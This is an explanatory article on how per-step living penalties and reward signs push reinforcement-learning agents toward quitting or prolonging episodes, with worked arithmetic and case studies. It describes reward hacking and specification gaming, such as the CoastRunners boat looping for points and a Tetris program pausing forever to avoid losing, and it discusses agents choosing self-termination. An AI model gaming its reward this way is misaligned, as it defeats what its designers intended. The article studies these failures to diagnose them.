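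Whether a per-step penalty is small depends on how long the task is. An early exit is worth more than finishing when the penalty, multiplied by the number of steps the agent would save, exceeds the reward it would give up.

### How discounting limits the cost of staying

Without discounting, the cost of staying has no upper limit. With a discount factor γ, staying forever costs only c/(1 − γ).

Let d = n − m, the number of moves that quitting saves. Substituting the discounted returns for the two exits gives a break-even penalty of

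c = (1 − γ)(γᵈG − X)/(1 − γᵈ).

As γ approaches 1, this becomes the earlier formula, (G − X)/d. For exits of +1 and −1, the results are:

| Moves saved by quitting | γ = 1 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.99 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.663 | 0.638 |
| 50 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 0.101 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.013 | 0.100 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

Discounting makes quitting slightly more attractive on a short task, because it shrinks the reward for finishing, but less attractive on a long one, because it also shrinks the penalties the agent would avoid by quitting. If the task is long enough, the goal contributes almost nothing, and the agent is effectively choosing between exiting and staying forever. The break-even penalty then levels off at −(1 − γ)X, which is 0.1 for an exit worth −1 when γ = 0.9.

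With discounting, staying forever is better than taking an exit with a negative reward if the per-step penalty is below (1 − γ) times the size of that reward. An agent that can safely avoid the exit then has no reason to choose it, however long the task is. With γ = 0.9, the textbook's penalty of 0.04 is below this limit.

That protection weakens quickly as the discount factor approaches 1. With γ = 0.99, the limit is only 0.01, and at a penalty of 0.04 quitting is better once it saves 51 moves, almost the same as with no discounting. The limit doesn't apply to an exit worth zero or more, since any living penalty makes such an exit better than staying forever.

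A designer can also fix the penalty and find the discount factor at which the agent's best policy changes. Kostlivá, Straka and Švarný do this for an unknown gridworld in *Discount factor influence to policy estimation analysis*. They use a few recorded episodes to work out the best policy under different discount factors, and study the values at which that policy changes. Raising γ gives more weight to a distant goal but also to the penalties on the way there, so the designer needs to recheck the break-even penalty after changing γ.

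## Why the sign of the reward matters when episodes can end

A living penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward for every step. In a task that never ends, or always lasts the same number of steps, this doesn't change which policy is best. It matters in BookGrid because episodes there vary in length.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Take an episode with T rewards and a return of G, and add a constant k to each reward. Without discounting, the new return is

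G + kT

and with discounting it is

G + k(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = G + k(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

If every episode has the same length, adding a constant k to every reward changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the policies keep their order. They also keep their order if the task never ends and the discount factor γ is below 1, because every return then changes by k/(1 − γ). But if episodes vary in length, each policy's undiscounted expected return changes by k times its expected episode length. A positive k therefore favours policies with longer episodes and a negative k favours those with shorter ones, and a large enough k can change which policy is best.

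Sutton and Barto address this in two exercises. The first uses their five-by-five grid, a task with no ending and with rewards of +10, +5, −1 and 0. Only the differences between these rewards matter, not their signs. Subtracting 11 from each reward makes them all negative (−1, −6, −12 and −11) and, at a discount factor of 0.9, lowers the value of every square by 110, so the best policy stays the same. The second exercise is about adding a constant to every reward in an episodic task, such as running a maze, which can change the best policy.

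In an extreme example from *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022), a grid gives a reward of −1 per step, so the best policy takes the shortest route to the goal. If 2 is added to every reward, each step earns +1 and every optimal policy avoids the goal. Knox and colleagues call a task variable-horizon if episodes of different lengths are possible from at least one state. Most tasks that end on success or failure are variable-horizon.

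A living penalty adds a negative constant k to the reward at every step. Once the penalty exceeds the break-even value, quitting earns a higher return than finishing, so a designer can't safely shift the rewards. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is safe, because it multiplies every return by that number too and so keeps the policies in the same order.

### Zero as the value of being finished

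When a designer adds a constant k to the reward for every step, the reward after the episode ends usually stays at zero, so the constant changes how taking another step compares with being finished. If k were also added to every step after the ending, forever, it would add k/(1 − γ) to the discounted return of every episode and would not change which policy is best.

If the agent can end the episode with no further reward or penalty, it should do so whenever the value of carrying on is below zero. Suppose BookGrid's start square had a third exit, worth 0, that the agent could take without moving. With a living penalty of 0.04, carrying on from the start has a value of 0.705, so the agent should ignore the new exit. That value falls to zero at a penalty of about 0.15, less than a tenth of the 1.564 needed to send the agent from the start to the −1 exit. An ending that the designer didn't think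 to assign a reward can therefore become the agent's best choice at a much smaller living penalty than an exit with a negative reward.

Temporal-difference methods, the family of learning algorithms that includes Q-learning, update each value estimate using the reward just received and the estimated value of the next state. When an episode ends, they also use zero for the next value. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that this makes endings look too bad when all rewards are positive and too good when all rewards are negative, and warns that many users may not know about this implicit bias.

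A value of zero after the ending is correct if nothing that happens afterwards matters to the designer, but wrong if the ending cuts off something that should have counted. Adding an offset to the rewards can change the optimal policy when episodes vary in length, although the paper says it doesn't.

### When every reward is negative

If every reward is negative and the agent can end the episode immediately, a penalty of any size makes ending better than continuing. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves this for a very general kind of agent.

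They work with AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that can learn any computable environment, though no computer could run it exactly. In each cycle the agent acts and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward. If no percept arrives, the agent can't act again, and Martin and colleagues define this as its death. AIXI's model of its environment assigns probabilities to the possible next percepts, and these may add up to less than one. They interpret the shortfall as the probability of death:

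L = 1 − Σ ν(e | history, action),

where ν(e | history, action) is the probability of percept e and the sum runs over all possible percepts.

Their first theorem shows that an agent maximizing its expected reward behaves exactly as if death were a state that yields a reward of zero forever. The model doesn't have to include this zero explicitly, because there are no rewards to add up after death.

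The next two theorems concern AIμ, a version of the agent that knows its true environment from the start. They assume that rewards are bounded and that at least one available action has a nonzero value. An action that leads to certain, immediate death has a value of zero. If all rewards are zero or more, the action with a nonzero value must have a positive one, so the agent avoids the fatal action. If all rewards are negative, every action that leaves the agent any chance of surviving has a negative value, so the agent chooses death. Shifting the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore makes death the best outcome instead of the worst.

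The result for positive rewards rules out only certain death, so an agent can still accept a risk of dying. If a safe action is worth 10, and another has a 10% chance of death but is worth 20 if the agent survives, the risky action is worth 18 on average and the agent should take it.

The theorems also don't carry over directly to an agent that must learn about its environment. AIXI has only one life, so it never observes its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that its estimated probability of dying on the course it actually follows tends to zero, even if the danger is real. A trained gridworld agent is closer to AIμ in this respect, because it starts again after every episode and can learn from experience which actions stop the penalties.

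Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety measure, so that an agent would terminate itself once it became capable enough. They acknowledge that such an agent would also be a safety risk, and that agents people can build may behave differently from the incomputable ones they study. Their negative-reward theorem does not apply to BookGrid, where the +1 exit can make continuing worth more than zero.

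### Termination bias and survival bias

Negative per-step rewards push an agent towards ending episodes, which is known as termination bias. Positive per-step rewards push it towards prolonging them, which is known as survival bias. Either bias can suit the task. For example, Sutton and Barto describe a pole-balancing task with a reward of +1 for every step before the pole falls, where the designer wants the agent to prolong the episode.

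Much of the experimental evidence on these biases comes from imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of from a reward written by the designer. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a second program called the discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's steps from the agent's. D is its estimate of the probability that a step came from the expert, and the agent earns more for steps with a higher D. Researchers have used several formulas to turn D into a reward:

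| Reward | Formula (natural logarithms) | Possible values | Reward when D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | −log(1 − D) | Zero or more | +0.69 |
| Negative | log D | Zero or less | −0.69 |
| Neutral | log D − log(1 − D) | Any | 0 |

As the agent gets better at imitating the expert, the discriminator becomes less able to tell them apart and D approaches 0.5. Each formula then gives a nearly constant reward on every step, about +0.69 for the positive formula and −0.69 for the negative one. A researcher who chooses between the formulas is therefore also choosing a living reward or a living penalty, perhaps without realizing it.

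Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, demonstrate survival bias with a three-state example. The expert goes from the first state to the second and then to the goal. A looping agent returns from the second state to the first once before going to the goal. The step back never appears in the demonstrations, so it earns about zero. The step from the first state to the second makes up half of the expert's steps and half of the looping agent's, so D is 1/2. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps and a quarter of the agent's, so D is 2/3. Under the positive formula, these two steps earn 0.69 and 1.10. With a discount factor of 0.99, going straight to the goal returns 1.78 and looping first returns 2.44. Going straight to the goal would return more only if the step to the second state earned less than about 2% of what the step to the goal earns,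 and here it earns 63%.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) calculate in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* that a perfect discriminator wouldn't solve the problem. They assume the discriminator gives a fixed positive reward for each action the expert would take and nothing for any other. An agent can then stop one step short of the goal and alternate between non-expert and expert actions forever. This loop earns γ/(1 − γ²) times as much as taking the last step, so the agent earns more by looping whenever γ is above about 0.618. At γ = 0.99, it earns about 50 times as much.

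Kostrikov and colleagues also tested survival bias on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so the agent had no information from the expert and received the same positive reward at every step. It still scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and higher than the score of an agent that copied the demonstrations directly. A good score on Hopper is therefore weak evidence that an imitation method has learned much from the expert.

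The same positive formula failed completely when a simulated robot arm had to learn from 600 human demonstrations to reach a block, or push one block next to another, in as few steps as possible. When Kostrikov and colleagues let the algorithm learn a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of fixing that reward at zero, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations.

On termination bias, they argue that the negative formula makes agents fail in tasks that reward survival. They also find that the neutral formula causes problems early in training, when the discriminator can easily recognize the untrained agent, so D is low and most rewards are negative. As a result, agents commonly end their episodes early instead of trying to imitate the expert.

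Choosing the right sign may not be enough on a harder task. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (2023) restricted its learned rewards to one sign and tested them on four tasks. Positive rewards were enough for Hopper but not for Walker, a two-legged robot. Negative rewards worked when a robot arm had to lift an object but not when it had to fit a nut onto a peg.

### A three-state test

In most tasks, these biases are hard to separate from everything else that affects an agent's score. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) adapts Kostrikov and colleagues' example into a pair of tests that isolate them. The agent starts in one state and moves to a second, where it can either go back or move to a terminal state. It can alternate between the first two states until the 10-step time limit. In EarlyTerm+, every reward is +1, so the agent should keep alternating until the limit. In EarlyTerm−,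 every reward is −1, so it should move to the terminal state as soon as it can.

Freire and colleagues ran three existing implementations of GAIL on both tests, giving each one demonstrations of the best behaviour and training it 15 times with different random seeds. Two matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third had the opposite results. A researcher who tested only one implementation on one task might have concluded that GAIL solves the problem perfectly or that it can't solve it at all.

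These tests show that the bias can be strong enough to determine the result, but they are deliberately simple. Every nonterminal step has the same true reward, and there is no goal to reach. In a task with a goal, the discriminator can also learn to distinguish some endings from the expert's.

### Tasks with a wrong ending

Jena and colleagues tested this in five small gridworlds. In Empty and DoorKey, the episode ends only when the agent reaches the goal or the time limit. In the other three, the agent can also end the episode without succeeding. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door and then the blue one, but opening the blue door ends the episode even if the red door is still closed. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode.

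The agents learned from 1,000 expert demonstrations, each about ten steps long. The researchers trained three agents for each reward and recorded 20 episodes from each. In one condition, they left the discriminator untrained, so that every step earned −0.69. The table gives the fraction of episodes that ended in success:

| Task | Wrong ending possible? | Positive | Negative | Constant −0.69 | Neutral |
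|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | No | 0.03 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DoorKey | No | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| GoToDoor | Yes | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| RedBlueDoors | Yes | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.91 |
| DistShift | Yes | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.97 |

Agents with positive rewards almost never succeeded, and their episodes ran to the time limit. Agents with negative rewards always succeeded when there was no wrong way to end the episode, but sometimes failed when there was one. In GoToDoor, their episodes were shorter on average than those of agents with neutral rewards. Termination bias would produce both shorter episodes and a lower success rate.

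The constant penalty produces the bias even without the demonstrations. In RedBlueDoors, the agent never succeeded, as one would expect if it skips the red door and opens the blue one straight away. In GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues explain that the agent opens the nearest door, which is red a quarter of the time. They report a success rate of 0.25 in the text but 0.38 in the table. DoorKey has no wrong ending, and the agent has to find a key before it can reach the goal, so its low success rate there must have another cause.

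With a trained discriminator, the effect is much smaller. The gap between negative and neutral rewards in GoToDoor is about two episodes out of 60, and with only three trained agents per reward, it could easily be due to chance. The gaps in the other two tasks with wrong endings are larger and in the same direction.

A trained discriminator can offset the penalty by giving a low enough D to the step that opens a wrong door. Suppose the red door is ten steps away, a wrong door is five steps away, and every step except opening the wrong door has D = 0.5. Without discounting, going to the red door returns −6.9. The first four steps toward the wrong door return −2.8, so opening it is the better choice unless D for that last step is below 1/64. A discriminator trained on 1,000 demonstrations may well output a value that low, but each extra step to the red door halves this threshold.

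Jena and colleagues argue that neutral rewards avoid both biases, but their proof assumes a perfect discriminator that gives equal and opposite rewards for expert and non-expert actions. Their reward formula is the same one that Kostrikov and colleagues criticized for producing negative rewards early in training. The two findings are compatible if the agents in these small grids recovered from the early bias as the discriminator's outputs became less one-sided.

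### Rewards learned from preferences

The sign can also be arbitrary when a program learns a reward function from people's preferences. In a common version, people compare two short clips of an agent's behaviour, and the program fits rewards that explain their choices, usually on the assumption that people tend to choose the clip with the higher total reward.

Knox and colleagues show that if the clips have the same length, these choices contain no information about a constant added to every reward, because the constant changes both totals by the same amount. But the constant can change the best policy when episodes can vary in length. Two reward functions can therefore fit the data equally well, even though one makes the agent hurry to the goal and the other makes it stay away. In their episodic gridworlds, learning rewards from these choices led to catastrophic performance unless they corrected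 for the problem. They suggest that this problem may partly explain why researchers often force every episode to have the same length.

Freire and colleagues saw the same thing in EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm−. The preference-learning program they tested compared clips of equal length, and every step in each task has the same reward, so it learned nothing from the comparisons. It kept its random initial reward function. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than random behaviour, depending on the sign of that initial reward.

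### False optima in a balancing task

Early termination can trap the learning process even when the best policy is the intended one. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (Hämäläinen, Toikka and colleagues, 2019) studies a pendulum that a controller has to balance upright. On each step, the cost is the square of the pendulum's angle from upright plus the square of the torque, so every reward is zero or negative. The controller applies a torque of θ times the angle. Because θ is the only adjustable number, the paper can plot the average cost of an episode against it.

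The best setting of θ is about −0.1, which pushes the pendulum back towards upright. Without early termination, there is also a false optimum near zero, a setting that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. There the controller saves effort by letting the pendulum hang down, and a program that improves θ in small steps can get stuck.

Hämäläinen and colleagues then ended the episode whenever the pendulum tipped more than 2 radians, or about 115 degrees, from upright. Designers often use such a rule to stop the agent from spending time in hopeless positions. Here the rule removed the incentive to let the pendulum hang but created a new false optimum at θ = 0.5, where the controller pushes the pendulum over as it starts to fall, ending the episode and avoiding further penalties.

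The new false optimum disappeared when they converted the costs into positive rewards or added a bonus for each step before termination. Both changes give the agent a reason to prolong the episode, which suits a balancing task but could produce survival bias in a task with a goal. They write that earlier work had not sufficiently emphasized the danger of combining termination with negative rewards.

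## Quitting because the agent never learned to finish

The false optimum in the pendulum task shows that an agent can settle on ending its episodes early even when it could do better. An agent that keeps quitting may therefore have one of two problems. In reward misspecification, the policy that maximises reward isn't the behaviour the designer wanted, so even a perfect learner would quit. In an exploration failure, finishing earns more reward, but the agent settles for quitting because it never learned to finish. The agent's behaviour looks the same in both cases, but fixing the first requires changing the task or its rewards, while longer training or better exploration may be enough to fix the second.

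### The wolf that ran into boulders

One example became famous on the Chinese internet. *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, an issue of ChinAI, Jeff Ding's newsletter of translations from Chinese, describes a game in which wolves hunt sheep. A wolf gained 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for running into a boulder and lost 0.1 for every second it took. After 20,000 training iterations, the designers found the wolves were getting worse at catching sheep. A wolf would run into a boulder instead, which killed it and stopped the time penalty.

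Catching a sheep was still the better outcome. A catch after t seconds returns 10 − 0.1t, and an immediate crash returns −1, so the catch is worth more if it takes less than 110 seconds.

A wolf that is still learning can't count on a catch, though. The newsletter doesn't give the length of a round, so suppose it is 60 seconds and the wolf is penalized for all of them whether or not it succeeds. If its chance of a catch is p, chasing returns 10p − 6 on average, which is better than the −1 for hitting a boulder only if p is more than one half. A wolf that catches a sheep in one round out of ten averages −5 from chasing, and it can cut its loss to 1 by hitting the nearest boulder.

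The chance it needs depends heavily on the length of the round and the size of the penalty:

| Round length | Chance needed at 0.1 per second | Chance needed at 0.05 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0% | 0% |
| 30 seconds | 20% | 5% |
| 60 seconds | 50% | 20% |
| 90 seconds | 80% | 35% |

If a catch ends the round and stops the penalty, the wolf needs less skill for chasing to be worthwhile. If successful chases last 20 seconds and failed ones last 60, it should chase once its chance of a catch is above 36%.

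Once a wolf starts crashing, it gets less practice at chasing, so its chance of a catch stays low and crashing remains the better choice. This would explain why the wolves got worse during training.

Sdust, one of the designers, said in a video that the main problem was too little training. When the designers increased the number of iterations, the wolf eventually learned to catch the sheep. This agrees with the arithmetic, since longer training should have made the wolf crash more reliably if crashing had been the best policy. But ChinAI gives no figures for the longer run, and some other change to the game might have helped.

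Many people on Weibo, a Chinese social network, saw their own burnout in the wolf. One compared the wolves to temporary workers who lose their youth with every second, and the sheep to promotions and marriages that never come. Running into the boulder was *tangping*, or "lying flat", a slang term for refusing to work overtime. Others blamed the designers' choice of rewards, and the newsletter's subtitle calls the system "misspecified". By the definition used here, the system wasn't misspecified as long as a wolf could learn to catch a sheep within 110 seconds. The comparison with discouraged workers is more accurate, because giving up made sense given the wolf's chances at the time, though not given what it could have learned to do.

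### The agent that left the room

Irpan (2018) recounts a similar story in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* about a coworker who was training an agent to navigate a room. Walking out of bounds ended the episode without a penalty, and the agent learned to leave quickly. According to Irpan, negative reward was plentiful and positive reward was too hard to achieve, so a quick ending worth 0 was better than a long episode that risked a loss. He heard the story secondhand and hasn't seen a video of it, but he finds it plausible.

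He tells it as an example of a badly defined reward, but "too hard to achieve" could also describe an agent that hadn't learned to reach the target, and the story doesn't include the numbers needed to tell which. Suppose that reaching the target added 10 to the return, each step subtracted 0.1 and the best route took 50 steps. Finishing would then return 5, so an agent that left would have failed to learn. If the agent reached the target in only 5% of its attempts, and each attempt lasted 50 steps, carrying on would return −4.5 on average and leaving would look better. If the best route took 150 steps, finishing would return −5, and even a perfect agent should leave.

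Irpan says that reward hacking, in which an agent gets more reward from an unintended solution than from the designer's, is the exception. In his experience, agents much more often get stuck on a poor policy because they explored too little or too much. This is one researcher's impression from 2018, not a count of cases, but it is a reason not to assume that the reward is at fault.

### The same pit for two reasons

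In a small grid, a program can compute the best policy exactly. *Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a browser-based teaching tool with a five-by-five grid whose rewards students can edit. The agent starts in the top left corner, and the goal is in the bottom right corner, eight steps away. Two pits, each four steps from the start, also end the episode. Moves are deterministic. The reward is +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for entering a pit, and −0.1 for each step that doesn't end the episode. The discount factor is 0.95.

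Jueng raised the pit reward to +5 and trained a Q-learning agent with ten different random seeds. All ten agents learned to go to a pit. He then raised the pit reward to +20, and all ten did the same. But value iteration, run on the same two versions of the grid, gave different answers:

| Pit reward | Return from the pit | Return from the goal | Best policy | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
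| +5 | 4.00 | 6.38 | Go to the goal | Go to a pit (10 of 10) |
| +20 | 16.86 | 6.38 | Go to a pit | Go to a pit (10 of 10) |

With +20, the reward is misspecified and the pit is the optimal choice for the agents, but with +5 they miss more than a third of the return they could get.

The pit reward at which the best policy changes can be worked out by hand. An agent going to the goal pays for seven steps and collects 10 on the eighth, which returns

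0.95⁷ × 10 − 0.1(1 + 0.95 + … + 0.95⁶) = 6.983 − 0.603 = 6.380.

An agent going to a pit worth R pays for three steps and collects R on the fourth, which returns

0.95³R − 0.1(1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) = 0.857R − 0.285.

The two are equal when R = (6.380 + 0.285)/0.857 = 7.774, the same threshold that Jueng found by computer search.

The agents fail at +5 because the pit is closer than the goal and ends the episode. Early in training, an agent wanders into a pit, and the +5 makes every step on the way there look better than the unexplored squares, whose estimates are still around zero, so the agent keeps going back. In the +5 runs, every training episode ended in a pit, even though the agent chose a random action 30% of the time. Because it never reached the goal, it couldn't learn that the goal was worth more.

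Jueng admits first misreading the +5 result as reward hacking. In the tool's 50-minute lesson plan, students now make both edits and compare the agent's behaviour with the best policy after each one.

### Comparing the agent with the best policy

If a task is small enough to solve, the designer can compute the best policy for the reward as written and see whether it quits. If it does, the reward is misspecified. If the best policy finishes but the agent quits, the agent has failed to learn. Freire and colleagues make the same comparison in their three-state tests, where the best policy is obvious in advance.

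The computation has to use the agent's discount factor. Without discounting, going to the goal in Jueng's grid returns 9.3, and a pit has to be worth more than 9.6 to beat it. A designer who ignores discounting would therefore conclude that an agent choosing a pit worth 9 had failed to learn, even though that choice is correct with a discount factor of 0.95.

The answer can also depend on where the agent starts, as in BookGrid. Where several actions are equally good, the designer should count any of them as correct. Jueng scored his agents this way when he tested the tool with its default rewards. After 50,000 episodes, they chose a best action in 98.5% of squares on average, and the few mistakes were in squares they rarely visited.

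A policy worse than the best one shows only that learning went wrong. A programming error or a learning rate that is far too low could also cause this. The training record helps narrow down the cause. If the agent never reached the goal, it had no chance to learn what the goal was worth. If it reached the goal often and still learned to quit, the designer should look for a fault in how it updates its estimates.

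### When the task is too large to solve

Nobody can compute the best policy for most video games or robot tasks, but the designer can compare the agent's return with that of another policy that finishes, such as a human player's or a hand-written program's. If that policy scores higher under the written reward, quitting can't be the best policy. A lower score is less conclusive, because a better way of finishing may exist.

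To show that the reward is misspecified, the designer needs an upper limit on the return from finishing. Suppose reaching the goal adds 10, each step subtracts 0.1, and no route is shorter than 150 steps. Without discounting, no policy that finishes can return more than −5, so an exit that returns 0 is better than finishing, however well the agent learns.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* explains that players of the boat-racing game CoastRunners earn points by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress around it. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Irpan describes an agent that gets more points by repeatedly collecting power-ups than by finishing. The agent's behaviour was enough to show that the unwanted strategy scored higher, so nobody had to solve the whole game to find this out.

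Other cases turn out the opposite way. In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) trained agents on MysteryPath, a grid in which an invisible path leads to a visible goal. Stepping off the path sends the agent back to the start. The path stays the same until the episode ends, at the goal or after 128 steps, so an agent that remembers where it stepped off can learn the path by trial and error. In one version, the only reward was +1 at the goal. Another version added a penalty of 1/128, or about 0.008, for each step off the path.

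With the penalty, agents with each of six kinds of neural network stopped falling, moved around on familiar safe squares until time ran out, and never reached the goal in 20 million steps of training. Malegaonkar and colleagues argue that the penalty leaves the best policy unchanged because falls are avoidable, but an agent that hasn't learned the path will usually have to fall a few times to find it. Their other results show that staying safe was still a mistake. When they gave the agents a small bonus for seeing new things, agents with one kind of network fell about 7 times per episode and reached the goal 63% of the time. The penalties for these falls totaled about 0.055 per episode. Even if every success came on the last possible step, the discounted return, not counting the bonus, would be about 0.28, compared with 0 for an agent that stays on safe squares.

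### How far the living penalty is to blame

A living penalty can contribute to an exploration failure even when it is below the break-even value. One way to judge its contribution is to consider what would happen without it.

In the wolf game, removing the time penalty would make chasing better than crashing for every wolf, since even one that never caught anything would get 0, compared with −1 for a crash. The penalty was too small to make crashing the best policy, but it was large enough to make crashing better than chasing badly, which a wolf has to do while it learns. The penalty could therefore be to blame even if Sdust is right that the wolf needed more training.

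In Jueng's grid, the positive pit reward drew the agents in, and the living penalty had little to do with the failure. Without the penalty, the pit reward needed to change the best policy would rise only from 7.774 to 8.145, and a pit worth +5 would still look better than unexplored squares. With the pit at +5, the penalty would have to be about 0.85 per step, more than eight times its actual size, to make going to the pit the best policy.

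MysteryPath provides the most direct evidence, because Malegaonkar and colleagues trained agents there with and without the penalty. The five kinds of network that had a memory reached the goal in 14% to 20% of episodes without the penalty, and never reached it with the penalty. The novelty bonuses raised the success rate of the two best kinds to between 55% and 59%. One of these bonuses averaged only about 0.3 times the penalty, so it can't have worked simply by offsetting the penalty. With either bonus, the agents the researchers timed reached the goal for the first time within about 10,000 steps.

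The penalty in MysteryPath isn't a living penalty, because it applies only to steps off the path. The researchers also ran a task with something closer to one, a penalty of 1/845 for every movement. The agent had to look at an object near the start, go down a corridor and choose the matching object at the end. The penalty made little difference. Three kinds of network succeeded about half the time with or without it, about as often as they would by guessing. The success rates of the two best networks fell from 76% to 68% and from 86% to 79%, well within the variation between runs.

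Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a place in the second task where the agent can wait without penalty. But they also mention that this task has an action with no penalty, so the agent could have waited there too. More likely, the agent keeps going to the end because guessing there earns the reward half the time, which easily outweighs the penalties for walking. In MysteryPath, by contrast, exploring brought penalties long before it brought any reward.

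However, *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) reports that subtracting a constant from every reward makes value-based agents explore more, and that adding a constant makes them explore less. Subtracting a constant makes the agent's initial value estimates optimistic, which is also how Koenig explained the effect of step penalties.

This effect can wear off before the agent succeeds. A wolf whose estimates start at zero will at first prefer almost any untried action to a boulder it has learned is worth −1. But if it has tried many ways of chasing without catching a sheep, the estimates for all of them may have fallen below −1, making the boulder the best option it has found.

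A larger penalty can't always solve this, either. In Jueng's grid, entering the +5 pit looks better than an untried action until the designer subtracts 5 from every reward, but subtracting more than about 0.79 already makes entering the pit the best policy. Starting the agent's estimates at 10 would encourage it to explore without changing which policy is best.

A penalty can also interfere with learning when there is no bad exit to aim for. *OGPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning robot controllers, reports that a robot trained with −1 per step may rush, which makes it fail more often and harms its later exploration. In one experiment, the average time per task fell quickly while the success rate stopped rising.

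## What stops the charge: death, pausing, inaction and short answers

The agents in MysteryPath avoided their penalty without ending the episode. The designers penalized only steps off the path, so the agents waited on safe squares. How an agent can avoid a penalty depends on what triggers it. An agent penalized at every time step has to end the episode to stop the penalties, but one penalized only for its actions can stop acting. A language model penalized for every word can reduce its penalty by writing less.

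### A trapped Pac-Man

UC Berkeley's introductory course has a second example of a living penalty in *Project 2* (2025), where students write programs that play Pac-Man, a game in which the player has to eat every dot in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The player loses 1 point for each move, and gains 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the player loses 500 points and the game ends.

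One of these programs uses minimax, which looks a few moves ahead and assumes the ghosts always make the moves that are worst for Pac-Man. On a small board called trappedClassic, it sends Pac-Man straight at the closest ghost. The instructors ask students to make sure they understand why, and explain that when death seems unavoidable, the program tries to end the game as soon as possible "because of the constant penalty for living".

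A Pac-Man that eats d dots and dies on move k scores

10d − k − 500.

If death is certain and no dot is within reach, dying on the first move scores −501 and dying on the fifth scores −505. Death loses 500 points either way, so the quickest death gives the best score. A nearby dot would change this, because its 10 points would outweigh the penalty for up to nine extra moves. Without the living penalty, every death would score −500, and the program would gain nothing by dying quickly.

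The project's figures for another board, minimaxClassic, show the same preference. The value of the starting position is 9, 8, 7 or −492 when the program looks one, two, three or four moves ahead, respectively. The 7 is the score for eating one dot and surviving three moves, so Pac-Man can stay alive at least that long. When the program looks four moves ahead, it finds that the ghosts can always catch Pac-Man. Dying on the fourth move would score 10 − 4 − 500 = −494, while dying on the second scores −492, so the program chooses to die two moves earlier for two more points.

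By default, the ghosts move at random, so death is much less certain than minimax assumes. Berkeley's minimax program won 665 of 1,000 games on minimaxClassic despite the minimax value of −492. On trappedClassic, students compare a faster form of minimax with expectimax, which averages over the ghosts' possible moves instead of assuming the worst. The minimax program always loses, while the expectimax program wins about half the time.

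Rushing at the ghost is therefore a bad mistake on that board. If an escape attempt takes ten moves whether or not it works, and the dots are ignored, winning scores 490 and losing scores −510, while rushing at the ghost scores −501. The attempt is worth making if the chance of winning is above 0.9%. If that chance were one half, rushing would be better only if the living penalty were above about 56 points per move, instead of the actual 1.

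The program behaves this way because it plans with the wrong model of the ghosts, not because the reward is misspecified or exploration failed. It wrongly concludes that it will lose, so it chooses the quickest loss to minimise the total living penalty.

The penalty doesn't make the minimax program win sooner, either. Every line of play that survives to the search limit contains the same number of moves, so it incurs the same total penalty. Only lines that end earlier incur less. The instructors warn that on larger boards Pac-Man is good at not dying but bad at winning, and may dither beside a dot without eating it. A win on those boards is usually too far ahead for the search to reach, so death is the only ending that can reduce the penalty.

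### The Tetris program that paused

Pausing looks like another way to stop the per-step penalty. In 2013, Tom Murphy wrote a program that played Nintendo games. In Tetris, it stacked the pieces badly, paused just before the next piece would have ended the game, and never resumed.

This happened without a living penalty. The program started from a recording of a person playing, found places in the game's memory where the numbers tended to rise, and counted further rises as progress. It then tried many sequences of button presses and kept those that led to the most progress. Pausing the game preserved that progress, some of which would probably have been erased by losing.

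The program also paused Bubble Bobble, a game about trapping monsters in bubbles, when its situation became difficult. It waited about a thousand frames, or 16 seconds, until one of its randomly generated plans looked good. Then it resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suspected that the program counted pausing as slight progress, because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising. If so, the program had a small reward for waiting, the opposite of a living penalty.

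Whether a living penalty would have discouraged the pause depends on whether the penalty still applies while the game is paused. Suppose that losing subtracts 100 points and each frame subtracts 1. If paused frames count, a pause of more than 100 frames, which is less than two seconds at 60 frames per second, subtracts more than losing immediately. If the designer penalizes only frames in which the game advances, pausing adds no penalty, and the agent can put off the loss forever.

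Discounting limits the total penalty for pausing, just as it limits the total penalty for staying on the grid. With a discount factor of 0.9, pausing forever gives the agent a higher return than losing 100, even if every paused step is penalized.

Murphy's program also sent Mario into a pit at the start of a level. Murphy thought this happened because going back one screen lost little progress and the program didn't count lives, so an agent that kills its character isn't necessarily escaping a time penalty.

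### When actions cost something and waiting is free

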